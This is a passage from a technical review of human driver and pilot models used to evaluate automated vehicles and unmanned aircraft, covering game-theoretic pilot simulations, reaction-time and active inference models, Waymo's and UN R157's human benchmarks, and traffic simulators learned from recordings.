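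*Counter-Factual Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Wolpert and colleagues, 2012) avoids this by having each player choose a policy at the start and follow it throughout. Reinforcement learning can then find the best policy for each level, as it does for level-k drivers. The researchers demonstrated the method on an attacker and an operator competing over a power grid for 100 time steps. The players no longer choose from a few random candidates, and their mistakes come from limited information and wrong beliefs about one another.

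In *Predicting Pilot Behavior in Medium Scale Scenarios*, Yildiz, Agogino and Brat apply this approach to 50 aircraft at one altitude on an 80 by 80 grid. The aircraft broadcast their positions and velocities through a system called ADS-B, and pilots steer without help from the ground. At each step, a pilot moves straight ahead or diagonally left or right. The pilot knows whether another aircraft is heading for each of eight nearby grid points, which moves lead back to the assigned path and towards the destination, and a few other facts. There are 2⁹ × 3³ = 13,824 possible observations. The reward penalises sharing a grid point with another aircraft (a separation violation), having close neighbours, leaving the path and changing direction.

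In one experiment, Yildiz and colleagues arranged the aircraft so that none would meet if they all flew straight. They then replaced some of the straight-flying pilots with level-1 pilots, who could steer. Violations rose at an increasing rate as the number of level-1 pilots grew. One likely reason is that a level-1 pilot expects everyone else to fly straight, which is true when only one pilot steers but false when all 50 do. Violations rose much further when pilots could check only three grid points instead of eight.

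Another experiment used random starting positions and the same mix of levels as Li and colleagues' highway traffic. Violations rose almost in proportion to the square of the number of aircraft. The number of pairs that could meet grows in the same way, from 780 with 40 aircraft to 3,160 with 80, so violations would rise similarly even if the aircraft ignored each other. We can therefore learn little about pilots from this result.

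### Sharing the sky with unmanned aircraft

Aviation authorities want evidence that unmanned aircraft are safe before allowing them into ordinary airspace, but there is little experience of mixing them with crewed aircraft. In *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airspace Integration* (2017), Musavi, Onural and colleagues simulated 180 crewed aircraft and one unmanned aircraft in an area of 600 by 300 km. They took the starting positions from real traffic over Colorado and moved aircraft from different altitudes to a single altitude to imitate the busier skies expected in future. Pilots could keep their heading or turn 45 degrees left or right. The unmanned aircraft followed a set route and used an automatic avoidance program. A separation violation meant coming within 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) of another aircraft.

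The researchers varied how much weight the pilots gave to safety relative to staying on route. Giving safety more weight reduced violations at first, but beyond a certain point violations rose again because pilots overreacted and their large detours disturbed the surrounding traffic. In 5,000 encounters isolated from other traffic, more weight on safety consistently helped. A test that simulates only one encounter at a time would therefore miss the harm that excessive caution causes in dense traffic.

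Musavi, Manzoor and Yildiz (2018), in *A 3D Game Theoretical Framework for the Evaluation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, added altitude to the simulation and increased the traffic to 188 crewed and three unmanned aircraft. A neural network replaced the table of observations. Pilots could also change their reasoning level during an encounter, switching with a probability of 50% if a conflict persisted after they had acted.

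Switching helps when two pilots are at the same level, because each is wrong about the other. At every check there is an even chance that exactly one of them switches. In 5,000 random encounters between pilots who could see 10 nautical miles, the violation rate was 11.9% when one pilot was exactly one level above the other and 41.2% when they were at the same level. Among encounters that a manoeuvre could have resolved, switching reduced the rate from 11.1% to 2.6%.

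These figures don't fit together well. If the 11.1% is the avoidable part of the 41.2%, about 30% of the encounters were impossible to resolve. The corresponding figure for pilots one level apart was 9.8%, although whether an encounter can be resolved should depend only on how it starts. Switching plausibly helps, but by how much is uncertain.

The two studies also had different results on who should give way. In the 2017 study, violations were lowest when only the unmanned aircraft had to avoid others, but in the 2018 study they were lowest when pilots and unmanned aircraft shared the task. This may be because pilots in the later study could correct their wrong assumptions. But the researchers also added a dimension and two more unmanned aircraft, so the cause isn't clear.

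The studies also differ in what they counted, which may matter even more. The earlier study counted only violations that involved the unmanned aircraft, while the later one describes its measure as the total among all aircraft. When only unmanned aircraft had to give way, the crewed aircraft kept their headings and couldn't avoid one another, so a total count would make this arrangement look worse. However, the label on the later study's chart suggests that the chart may still show only violations between crewed and unmanned aircraft. Until it is clear which violations the later study counted, neither result is a sound basis for a rule about who gives way.

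### Predictions for systems that don't exist yet

None of these studies fitted the pilots' goals to recorded decisions. Lee and Wolpert set the weights by hand and recommended refining the model with experimental data. The mix of levels isn't based on data from pilots either.

In their 2017 study, Musavi and colleagues compared their simulated flight paths with more realistic ones. They took five sample encounters from Lincoln Laboratory's encounter model, chosen because the aircraft did not change altitude or speed to avoid each other, and gave their simulated pilots the same starting conditions. The paths were similar. In one encounter, the closest approach came after 42 seconds instead of 40, and the distance differed by 0.05 nautical miles, or about 300 feet. That error is small when the required separation is 5 nautical miles, but it is more than half the horizontal distance that defines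 a near mid-air collision. Five encounters between crewed aircraft are also weak support for predictions about mixed traffic. Musavi and colleagues acknowledge that validation "cannot be accepted as completed" without real data from such airspace.

Despite these weaknesses, the approach can address questions that response rates cannot. Radar recordings of climb and descend advisories don't show how often pilots would obey an instruction to turn left, or how they would react to an unmanned aircraft not yet allowed in their airspace. With a model based on goals, engineers can change the equipment and calculate the pilots' new behaviour. This works only if the model represents the pilots' goals correctly and those goals stay the same when the equipment changes.

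Existing recordings could test the second condition. Researchers could fit the weights, M and M′ to Londner and Moss's encounters away from parallel approaches, then predict how rarely pilots on parallel approaches follow an advisory that opposes their current climb or descent. The present utility function might fail because it has no term for having to abandon a landing. If a version with one fixed set of weights succeeded, its predictions for a new kind of alert would deserve some trust. The model would have no advantage over a table of response rates if each situation needed its own weights.

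## Modelling late reactions and setting a human benchmark

Lee and Wolpert's simulated pilots always notice the other aircraft and start to manoeuvre five seconds after the alert. On the road, many crashes begin with a driver who was looking elsewhere, or who saw the other car but took too long to recognise the danger. Psychologists model these errors by making reaction time depend on the situation. Companies and regulators also use such models as the human benchmark that an automated car has to match.

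### How evidence builds up to a reaction

Engineers have often given simulated drivers a fixed reaction time, such as 1.25 seconds after the lead vehicle brakes. But in four driving-simulator experiments where the lead vehicle braked unexpectedly, average reaction times ranged from 1.04 to 3.16 seconds. Drivers reacted fastest when the lead vehicle was close and braked hard.

Evidence accumulation models explain this pattern. The driver gathers evidence of a problem and reacts once there is enough:

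dA/dt = k·s(t) − c·A + noise.

Here A is the evidence gathered so far, s(t) is the strength of the signal at time t, k is the driver's sensitivity to it, and c is the rate at which old evidence fades. The driver reacts when A reaches a threshold, usually set to 1.

When a lead car brakes, the main signal is looming, the rate at which the car's image grows in the driver's eye. A car of width w at distance d fills an angle of about w/d radians. If nothing fades and there is no noise, A is simply k times the growth of that angle since the braking began. Suppose the lead car is 1.8 metres wide and k is 100, so that the driver reacts once the angle has grown by 0.01 radians. In the earlier example of two cars at 15 metres per second, the first brakes at 3 m/s² and the gap after t seconds is 20 − 1.5t² metres. The angle has grown by 0.01 radians when the gap is down to 18 metres, which happens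 after 1.15 seconds. The same driver reacts at different times in other situations:

| Starting gap | Lead car's braking | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 3 m/s² | 1.15 s |
| 20 m | 6 m/s² | 0.82 s |
| 30 m | 3 m/s² | 1.69 s |

The driver then needs about 0.2 seconds to move a foot to the brake, which brings the total in the first case to 1.35 seconds. A follower who brakes no harder than the lead car has to start within 1.33 seconds to avoid touching it, so this driver must brake slightly harder.

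The fading term prevents a steady signal from raising A above ks/c, so a driver who closes on a slow truck very gradually may not react until the signal gets stronger. Noise makes the same driver react early on one occasion and late on another. The threshold reflects a compromise, since a low one makes drivers brake for harmless events and a high one makes them brake too late.

### Glances away from the road

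A driver who looks at a phone gathers little or no evidence from the road. Suppose the lead car in the first case starts to brake just as the driver begins a two-second glance at the phone. When the driver looks up, the gap has shrunk to 14 metres and the car's image is growing quickly. The model reacts 0.16 seconds later, which is too fast for a person, so a realistic version needs a minimum time for perception. Even with this fast reaction, the driver has to brake at 5.1 m/s² to stop in time, compared with 3.0 m/s² for the attentive driver.

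Average glance length is a poor guide to the risk. A driver might make nine one-second glances and one three-second glance away from the road. The long glance accounts for three of the 12 seconds spent looking away, so a hazard that appears while the driver's eyes are off the road has a 25% chance of appearing during that glance. Only the long glance can leave the driver unaware of the hazard for more than two seconds after it appears. A simulation that gives every glance the average length of 1.2 seconds would never produce such a delay.

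Drivers also tend to glance away when they expect nothing to happen. A simulation that spreads these glances evenly over a trip will produce the wrong number of crashes, even if their lengths are right.

### Starting the clock at the moment of surprise

In an experiment, researchers measure reaction time from the moment they make the lead car brake, but in ordinary traffic it is often unclear when to start timing. A driver approaching a red light expects the car in front to brake and has no reason to respond at once to its brake lights. If a researcher starts timing when those lights come on, an alert driver can appear to take several seconds to react.

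Engström and colleagues at Waymo proposed in 2022 that the clock should start with the first surprising evidence of a conflict. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, describe the response itself as a gradual accumulation of such evidence. To apply the idea to video, an analyst first writes down what the driver expected, such as "the car ahead will keep going". The analyst then marks the moment when something first contradicts this expectation and the moment when the danger has become clear. For rear-end conflicts, the second moment comes when looming reaches 0.05 radians per second. The time between the two is the ramp-up time, and the formula for the reaction time is

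reaction time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time (in seconds).

In the example with a 20-metre gap and braking at 3 m/s², looming reaches that level after 1.93 seconds, so the formula gives a reaction time of 1.54 seconds. If the lead car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, the ramp-up time is 1.17 seconds and the reaction time is 1.18 seconds. Both reaction times include the time taken to move the foot.

Engström's team fitted the formula to 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving their own cars. They left out drivers who were looking away or seemed drowsy, and events in which the driver never responded, so the formula describes only attentive drivers who reacted. For the four simulator experiments, it predicted 0.94 seconds where the average reaction time was 1.04 seconds, and 2.36 seconds where it was 3.16. It predicted the averages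 much better than a fixed 1.25 seconds would, but four averages are a small test, and three of the experiments had longer ramp-up times than any in the fitted data.

Marking videos by hand is slow and partly subjective. A computer can instead measure surprise as −log P, where P is the probability that a prediction made a moment earlier assigned to what happened. Suppose a traffic model predicts the sideways position of a car in the next lane with a bell curve whose standard deviation is 0.2 metres. A position 0.6 metres from the centre of the curve is about 90 times less likely than the centre itself, so the surprise is 4.5 units higher there. The program feeds this signal, instead of looming, into an accumulator. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues also suggest using such measures to judge how predictable an automated car is to the people around it.

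### Active inference

An accumulator determines when a driver reacts but not what the driver does next. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, covers both. It treats perception and action as ways to keep the world close to what a person expects and prefers. A driver expects to stay in lane, make progress and not crash, and chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy. For this purpose, that quantity is

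expected free energy = −(pragmatic value) − (epistemic value).

Pragmatic value is high when a plan is expected to lead to preferred outcomes, and works much like utility in the earlier models. Epistemic value is high when a plan is expected to reduce uncertainty, for example by moving over to see past a parked van. An earlier model by Engström and colleagues used epistemic value to represent drivers who divide their attention between the road and another task. While the driver looks away, their uncertainty about the road grows, which raises the epistemic value of looking back.

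Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, extended that model to emergencies. At each time step, their simulated driver goes through these stages:

1. It estimates the other car's distance and speed from the size and growth of its image, and cannot detect growth below a threshold.
2. It imagines many possible paths for the other car, giving more weight to those that follow the rules of the road. If the other car has already broken a rule, this preference weakens.
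3. It works out how badly its present plan would turn out and adds the result to a running total of surprise.
4. If the total is below a threshold, it extends the present plan by one step. If the total reaches the threshold, it searches a limited number of new plans and takes the best one it finds.

In one simulated run, both cars travelled at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds apart, before the lead car braked hard. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise to react and 0.2 to change pedals, for a total of 1.4 seconds. Across 896 runs with different speeds and gaps, reaction times followed the trend in a review of human experiments.

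The second comparison used a driving-simulator study in which an oncoming car suddenly crossed into the participant's lane at a steep, medium or shallow angle, with 21 or 22 participants for each angle. Most people avoided the car by steering when the angle was steep or shallow, but most crashed when it was medium, because the car headed straight at them and neither side offered a clear way out. The model reproduced this pattern, crashing in 82% of medium-angle incursions. That figure fell to 52% when the model could consider ten times as many plans. Limited planning therefore accounts for some of the crashes, and uncertainty about where the other car will go accounts for many of the rest.

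Schumann and colleagues set the model's parameters by hand to fit these two scenarios, then tested the model unchanged on a third, in which a car turns right on red into the driver's path. The car either started from a standstill or drove through without stopping, and each version had 26 human responses. Like the human drivers, the model avoided most crashes in the first version and often crashed in the second. Its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs. This is the best evidence for the model, because fitting could not have produced the match.

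The model matched people less well in shallow incursions, where it usually steered at least half a second later than they did. Its reaction times also varied less than theirs, because every run used the same simulated person. In the harder intersection case, about a tenth of the participants hit the other car without any visible reaction, perhaps because they were distracted, and the model doesn't represent such drivers. It also assumes that the other car won't respond to what the driver does, so it can't yet represent two drivers negotiating a merge.

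### Which mechanisms a driver model needs

Schumann and colleagues also removed the model's mechanisms one at a time, which gave them seven simpler drivers to compare with people.

| Mechanism removed | What changed |
|---|---|
| Accumulation of surprise | Much faster reactions; no crashes with the car that turned without stopping, but frequent crashes in shallow incursions |
| Uncertainty about the other car's path | No crashes in the incursions or at the intersection |
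| Expectation that others obey the rules | Almost no crashes at the intersection, but needless caution in ordinary traffic |
| Looming, or only its detection threshold (two versions) | Braking too early when the lead car was far ahead |
| Time to change pedals | Braking about 0.2 seconds too early |
| Epistemic value | Little change |

The most useful result for safety testing is that several simplifications made the simulated driver better than a person. A model that leaves out uncertainty, or the assumption that other people will yield, avoids crashes that humans have. The comparison would be stronger if each simpler version had been tuned separately, because a higher threshold might make up for a missing mechanism.

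Markkula and colleagues made a similar comparison for drivers and pedestrians in *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration of computational psychological theory* (2023). Their full model combined imperfect perception, beliefs about the other person's intentions, game theory, long-term payoffs and evidence accumulation. It reproduced patterns in recorded road crossings that simpler versions could not, and predicted how encounters ended in a separate dataset. Both studies suggest that adding a delay to an otherwise ideal driver isn't enough to model a human one. Their emphasis differs because a pedestrian has to work out what the driver intends, while someone facing a sudden incursion has little time to do that.

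### NIEON, the driver who never looks away

In 2022, Waymo released a test of its cars against a modelled human called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". This driver is always sober and alert and never looks away from the danger. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues point out in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that no such person exists. NIEON's reaction time comes from the surprise method, with separate formulas for a wide range of conflicts. It brakes at up to 8.3 m/s² and takes about 0.28 seconds to reach that level. For each emergency, the researchers simulated NIEON braking straight ahead, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right. They excluded swerves that left the road or hit something beside it.

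The test began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs and other records, and 72 of those were suitable for simulation. Waymo's software took the place of one driver at a time. In 39 simulations, it replaced the person who had to respond to someone else's mistake. Three of these were rear-end impacts that the car in front could not have avoided, which left 36 simulations.

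| Result in the 36 avoidable crashes | Waymo's car | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided before an emergency developed | 20 | Same 20, by design |
| Avoided by emergency action | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk in the 16 emergencies | 93% | 84% |

Avoiding two more crashes out of 16 could easily be luck. The injury result is more convincing, because Waymo's car had a lower injury risk in all six crashes that NIEON failed to avoid. All six involved a vehicle turning left across the simulated car's path. Waymo's advantage came mainly from reacting earlier, and in three of the six NIEON had not begun to respond before impact.

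The comparison covers only the last moments before a crash. NIEON takes over from Waymo's car at the start of each emergency, so it starts with the car's speed and position. Waymo's software avoided 20 of the 36 crashes without any emergency action, and the benchmark cannot show whether a careful person would have done the same. In one case, the risk of serious injury was higher with NIEON than in the original crash, because Waymo's car was travelling slightly faster than the original driver. Waymo designed both the car and the benchmark, although the reconstruction firm didn't know who would use its work.

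SAE International, an engineering society, listed Scanlon and colleagues' study for publication in April 2026, but its results are for the 2022 software. Waymo's newest benchmark is ReD (Reference Driver). Waymo (2026) announced in June that it uses ReD to assess how well its cars avoid crashes, and that the model is based on the active inference research with Schumann's group, by then published in *Nature Communications*. ReD needs no hand-marked videos and, unlike NIEON, can represent a driver who slows down before an emergency develops. The announcement gives no results for Waymo's cars against ReD and does not mention retiring NIEON. Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so outsiders can examine the underlying model.

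### The reference drivers in UN Regulation 157

Regulation 157 applies the same idea to the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, which take over on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The first version limited these systems to 60 km/h, according to the text reproduced by MarkLines, an automotive information service. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records that in June 2022 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the 01 series of amendments, which raised the limit to 130 km/h and provided for lane changes. Annex 3 of the 2023 text has two reference drivers, and researchers were still testing that version in 2025.

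*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the reference drivers separate preventable crashes from unpreventable ones. If the reference driver avoids a crash in simulation, the automated car should avoid it too.

The first model, from Japan, has fixed delays. Wang and colleagues report that its developers took the settings from emergency braking experiments with trained drivers. When another car cuts in, the reference driver ignores it until it has drifted more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, or 1.15 seconds in all. The driver brakes only if the cars would collide in less than two seconds at their current speeds. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s².

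The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, uses graded levels of risk instead of a single trigger. When one of its measures detects that a driver is no longer driving defensively, the model can slow gently before the situation becomes critical, but like the first model, it does not steer.

### A cut-in at two reaction times

Suppose the automated car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). A car in the next lane is 23 metres ahead, travelling at 20 metres per second, when it drifts far enough to alert the first reference driver. The gap closes at v = 10 metres per second. With a reaction time of r, full braking b and a build-up time of u, the reference driver needs a gap of

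v(r + u/2) + v²/(2b) − bu²/24.

| | Reaction time 1.15 s | Reaction time 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Gap lost before braking starts | 11.5 m | 15.0 m |
| Gap lost from then until the speeds match | 9.5 m | 9.5 m |
| Gap needed | 21.0 m | 24.5 m |
| Outcome with a 23 m gap | Avoids the crash with 2 m to spare | Hits the other car at 4.7 m/s (17 km/h) |

With the regulation's delay, the crash counts as preventable, and an automated car that crashes in this scenario does worse than the benchmark. If the modeller had chosen a delay of 1.5 seconds, the same crash would count as unpreventable. At this closing speed, each tenth of a second in the reference driver's reaction time changes the required gap by a metre.

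The two-second rule matters even more at high speed. It leaves the reference driver a gap of at most 2v metres when braking starts, where v is the closing speed in metres per second. Above a closing speed of about 26 metres per second (93 km/h), this gap is too short to avoid a collision, however early the cut-in began. This could happen when a vehicle doing 35 km/h pulls out ahead of an automated car doing 130 km/h. On its own, the first model would class the crash as unpreventable, even if a cautious person would have slowed down on seeing such a slow vehicle in the next lane.

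### Do the benchmarks match careful drivers?

The developers of the Fuzzy Safety Model had compared both reference drivers on ordinary motorway traffic filmed by drones. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, were the first to publish a test on real emergencies. They used 38 near-crashes from SHRP2 in which another car cut in and the driver braked to avoid it. They reconstructed the other car's path from video, then replaced the human driver with each of the two models.

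| Compared with the human driver | First model (fixed delays) | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, without a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |

Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model isn't as competent as the regulation requires, and that the second seems too careful, perhaps because it reacts to small sideways movements.

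The model's three crashes are weaker evidence against it than they appear, because the sample contained only near-crashes, in which every human driver had by definition avoided a collision. The 685 recorded events from which the sample came included three crashes. A perfect model of those drivers, with their normal variation, might also crash in a few of the 38 events if they were repeated. The selection also affects timing, because the study's software found many of the events by detecting hard braking. Some of these drivers may have braked unnecessarily, in which case the model's lack of response in four events was not a failure. The overall pattern is harder to explain away, since the first model responded later than ordinary volunteers, or not at all, in 31 of the 38 events.

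The choice between the two models makes a large difference, and if both are acceptable, a company has a reason to prefer the easier one, although it can use the stricter one. In the regulation's defence, its text says only that guidance "can be taken" from the models. Olleja and colleagues recommend adding the urgency of the situation to the models and checking them against several measures in each type of conflict. Scanlon and colleagues had also criticised fixed reaction times, arguing that a delay measured in one kind of event may be wrong in another. The surprise method and ReD both let urgency affect the reaction, but no one has yet published a test of either on these 38 cut-ins.

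*Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader criticism, that simulated tests concentrate on avoiding collisions and neglect the rest of good driving. Waymo's own results support this criticism, since most of the avoidable crashes in Chandler never became emergencies once its software was driving. ReD could address part of the criticism by simulating early caution.

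Greater realism makes it harder to set a benchmark, because an accurate model of human drivers also reproduces their crashes. The published active inference model crashed in 82% of medium incursions, and most participants crashed in them too. If a benchmark kept those settings, an automated car that crashed in half of these encounters would pass. Waymo describes ReD as careful and competent, which implies a higher standard than that of a typical participant. Choosing how much higher to set the standard is a decision about acceptable risk that data on human reactions cannot settle.

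## Learning human driving from recorded traffic

The models described so far start from a theory of how people choose or react, and use data to set a few parameters. A neural network can instead learn the whole policy from recorded traffic. Researchers then don't have to specify what drivers want or how they reason, and the network can pick up habits that no theory mentions. This approach needs a lot of data, but the sensors on robotaxis supply plenty. The training part of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset has about 487,000 nine-second scenes.

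### Behaviour cloning and its compounding errors

The simplest method is behaviour cloning. From each moment of a recording, the program takes the situation s that a driver faced and the action a that the driver took. It then adjusts the policy π to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, by minimising

L = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ),

where the sum runs over all N recorded moments. An action that the policy considered 90% likely adds 0.11 to the sum, and one that it considered 10% likely adds 2.3.

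This loss measures the policy's errors only in situations that real drivers got into. In a simulation, the policy's own actions determine what comes next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains that after one mistake the policy may face situations unlike any in the recordings, so its errors compound. For example, a simulated car may drift towards the kerb, but the recordings contain few examples of how to steer back because real drivers seldom drift that far.

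Suppose a simulated driver makes a mistake in 0.1% of time steps, at ten steps a second, and never recovers. It spends an average of 3.2 steps off course in an eight-second run and 250 in an 80-second run, almost 80 times as many in a run ten times as long. In general, according to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), a learner with an error probability of ε per step does worse over H steps than the driver it copies by at most about εH², or H if that is smaller. If the simulated driver recovered from every mistake within five steps, the averages would be at most 0.4 and 4 steps, and the time off course would grow only in proportion to the length of the run.

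One way to teach recovery is DAgger, in which the learner drives, an expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and the learner trains again on the enlarged dataset. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) explains that error then grows in proportion to H rather than as εH², provided that mistakes are recoverable. But Rahmani and colleagues point out that repeatedly asking an expert is expensive and hard to scale. Researchers who simulate traffic therefore usually try to teach recovery from the recordings alone.

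Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, show that a policy with a low loss can still drive badly. Their cloned policy matched 97% to 99% of the recorded actions in 30 minutes of driving. When it controlled every car in the same 200 scenes, 14% of the cars hit another car and 13% left the road. The off-road figure is weak evidence of compounding errors, because replaying the recorded actions also took cars off the road more than 12% of the time. Flaws in the data are less likely to explain the collisions.

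### Predicting movement like text

The leading imitation models now borrow their design from language models. *SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cuts recorded paths into half-second pieces and groups similar pieces to form a fixed vocabulary of "motion tokens". At each step, a neural network uses the map and the past tokens of nearby road users to assign a probability to every possible next token. It is trained with the same loss as behaviour cloning. To run a simulation, the program draws a token for each road user from these probabilities, moves all the road users accordingly and repeats. Because the draws are random, the same driver can yield in one run and go in another.

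SMART's training adds noise so that the network can better handle its own errors. The program sometimes swaps the correct token for a similar one, and the network has to continue from the slightly wrong position. Combined with changes to how the network reads maps, this helped mostly in unfamiliar places. When Wu and colleagues trained on nuPlan recordings and tested on Waymo's, the combination raised the score for interactions between road users from 0.593 to 0.785, but the score fell slightly, from 0.827 to 0.803, when they used Waymo's data for both training and testing.

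Larger versions also predict better. A tenfold increase in size cut the prediction loss by about 30%. But Waymo's realism score, which compares simulated traffic with recordings on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.759 for a model with 7 million parameters to 0.761 for one with 101 million.

The training loss treats a token that causes a crash like any other wrong token. Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, therefore added reinforcement learning to produce SMART-R1. They first let the model drive whole scenes and trained it to choose, from its most likely tokens, the one closest to the recording, which teaches it to return to a realistic path. They then rewarded scenes with a realism score above 0.77, roughly the model's average, and penalised those below. A final round of imitation learning restored driving behaviour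 that the reinforcement learning had weakened.

SMART-R1 topped Waymo's leaderboard with a score of 0.7858 when Pei and colleagues submitted it. The gain was small: a model of the same size fine-tuned only by imitation scored 0.7846. The test score was also the training reward, so some improvement was expected, and it is little evidence of realism in respects that the score doesn't measure.

### Self-play with a penalty for leaving human habits

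Self-play starts from reinforcement learning instead. Every car in the simulation uses the same policy, which learns to get each car to its destination without crashing. The policy also learns to recover from mistakes, because it is trained in situations that its own driving creates. But nothing in this training makes the cars drive like people. It doesn't favour one side of the road, and the cars may pass much closer together than humans would, since each car only meets copies of itself.

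The remedy is a penalty for departing from a human policy h, learned beforehand from recordings. In simplified form, training maximises

average reward − β × D,

where D measures the divergence between the two policies and β is the penalty weight. With β = 0, the cars ignore human habits. With a very large β, training amounts to behaviour cloning again, including its bad actions.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky call their version human-regularised PPO, after the reinforcement learning algorithm it extends. It uses the divergence D = Σ h(a) log(h(a)/π(a)), and weights the penalty by 0.06 and the reinforcement objective by 0.94. The table gives the share of cars that hit another car in 10,000 new scenes.

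| | Behaviour cloning | Self-play | Self-play with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy controls every car | 14.1% | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| Policy controls one car among replayed drivers | 14.4% | 27.3% | 14.7% |

A policy trained by pure self-play drives well among copies of itself but badly among recorded humans. The penalty removes much of that gap, although in new scenes the resulting policy does no better among recorded humans than cloning does. The replayed drivers can't react, so some collisions with them are not the policy's fault. Cornelisse and Vinitsky took their human demonstrations from the autonomous vehicles that made the recordings, because those vehicles' positions were the most accurate. If software was driving in some of these scenes, the demonstrations include driving that isn't human.

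Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, replaced the small cloned policy with a SMART-type model as the reference. The reference takes in the whole scene, while each simulated driver gets only its surroundings within 50 metres. The full objective is

average of [task reward + α log h(a)] − β × Σ π(a) log(π(a)/h(a)).

The α term rewards each action for being likely under the human model, and the β term compares the probabilities of all the actions. Only the β term helped much. The realism score was 0.70 without any human signal, 0.69 with the α term and 0.73 with the β term. Dropping the reward for reaching a destination raised the score to 0.74.

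The resulting policy has about 65,000 parameters, a fiftieth as many as the reference model, and simulates 212 scenes a second, compared with 22 for SMART. It scored 0.741, higher than the researchers' own small version of SMART (0.720) but lower than a fine-tuned one (0.766).

### What the penalty does to human mistakes

A single choice with fixed utilities shows what β trades off. With the SPACeR penalty and no α term, the best policy is

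π(a) ∝ h(a) exp(Q(a)/β).

This is the logit rule with λ = 1/β, multiplied by how often people take each action. The human-regularised PPO penalty runs in the other direction and leads to

π(a) = β h(a) / (β + Q̄ − Q(a)),

where Q̄ is the policy's average utility. That is the rule that the mutation equation in EvoQRE produces, with human habits in place of uniform randomness. Suppose people brake too late in 1% of cases, and doing so costs 5 units of utility:

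| Penalty weight β | Late braking, human-regularised PPO penalty | Late braking, SPACeR penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17% | 0.007% |
| 10 | 0.67% | 0.61% |
| Very large | 1% | 1% |

Both penalties make serious mistakes rarer than they are among people, and the direction of the divergence can change how often those mistakes occur by a factor of 25. Adding an α term distorts the choice further. If α equals β and two actions are equally useful, the simulated driver chooses an action 6% of the time that people choose 20% of the time. This fits the loss of variety that Chang and colleagues saw when they used the α term alone.

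In practice, these simulated drivers crash far more often than people do because they still drive imperfectly. Training therefore replaces human mistakes with different ones, so the collision rate in such a simulation is not an estimate of human error.

Chang and colleagues also tested 38 driving programs in replayed traffic, in traffic controlled by their agents, and in traffic controlled by a fine-tuned SMART model. The programs' scores with the agents agreed less with their replay scores than their scores with SMART did. The researchers take the lower agreement as a sign that their agents react more realistically. They could be right, since replay causes false collisions, but agents that behaved absurdly would also lower the agreement. A better test would compare the scores with each program's record on real roads.

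### NeuralNDE and the frequency of crashes

To estimate an accident rate, a simulation needs crashes about as often as real traffic has them. American drivers crash roughly once in a million miles, and small errors in a learned policy easily swamp such a low rate. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, dealt with this by correcting the learned behaviour while the simulation runs. Their system, NeuralNDE, works as follows:

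1. A neural network predicts the next movements of all vehicles from their recent paths. It learned by imitation, and also by trying to fool a second network that had to tell simulated paths from recorded ones.
2. A "conflict critic" checks whether these movements would lead to a dangerous conflict.
3. If so, the program lets the conflict happen with a certain probability, which depends on the paths involved.
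4. Otherwise, a "safety mapping" network, trained beforehand on physics and driving rules, changes the movements to avoid it.

The probability in the third step sets the crash rate. If the uncorrected network would crash 500 times in a million miles and real drivers crash once in the same distance, the program should accept about one conflict in 500. Yan and colleagues calibrated these probabilities to match the real crash rate and mix of crash types.

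The researchers' main test site was a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, with the fourth-highest crash rate in the state. Roadside sensors recorded vehicle positions 2.5 times a second, and the researchers also had crash videos and police reports. They simulated about 15,000 hours of traffic in runs of up to an hour, whereas most learned simulators can run for only seconds. They report that speeds, distances between vehicles, yielding, crashes and near-misses matched those at the real roundabout.

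The simulator matches real crash rates and crash types partly because it was calibrated to them. Crash severity and the timing of near-misses are better tests. For near-misses, the researchers measured the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it. Even a good match only shows that the simulator reproduces traffic among human drivers. The calibrated probabilities may not apply if an automated car causes unusual conflicts. The method also needs local crash records, which most public datasets lack. Testers with such a simulator can make dangerous behaviour more frequent and correct for this in the final estimate.

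### Copying errors without their causes

A driver model learned from recorded traffic may not be boundedly rational, even if it behaves like a person with limited attention and knowledge, because the model need not contain those limits. Traffic recordings show where a car went but not whether its driver was looking at a phone, so distraction appears in the training data as unexplained variation in when people brake.

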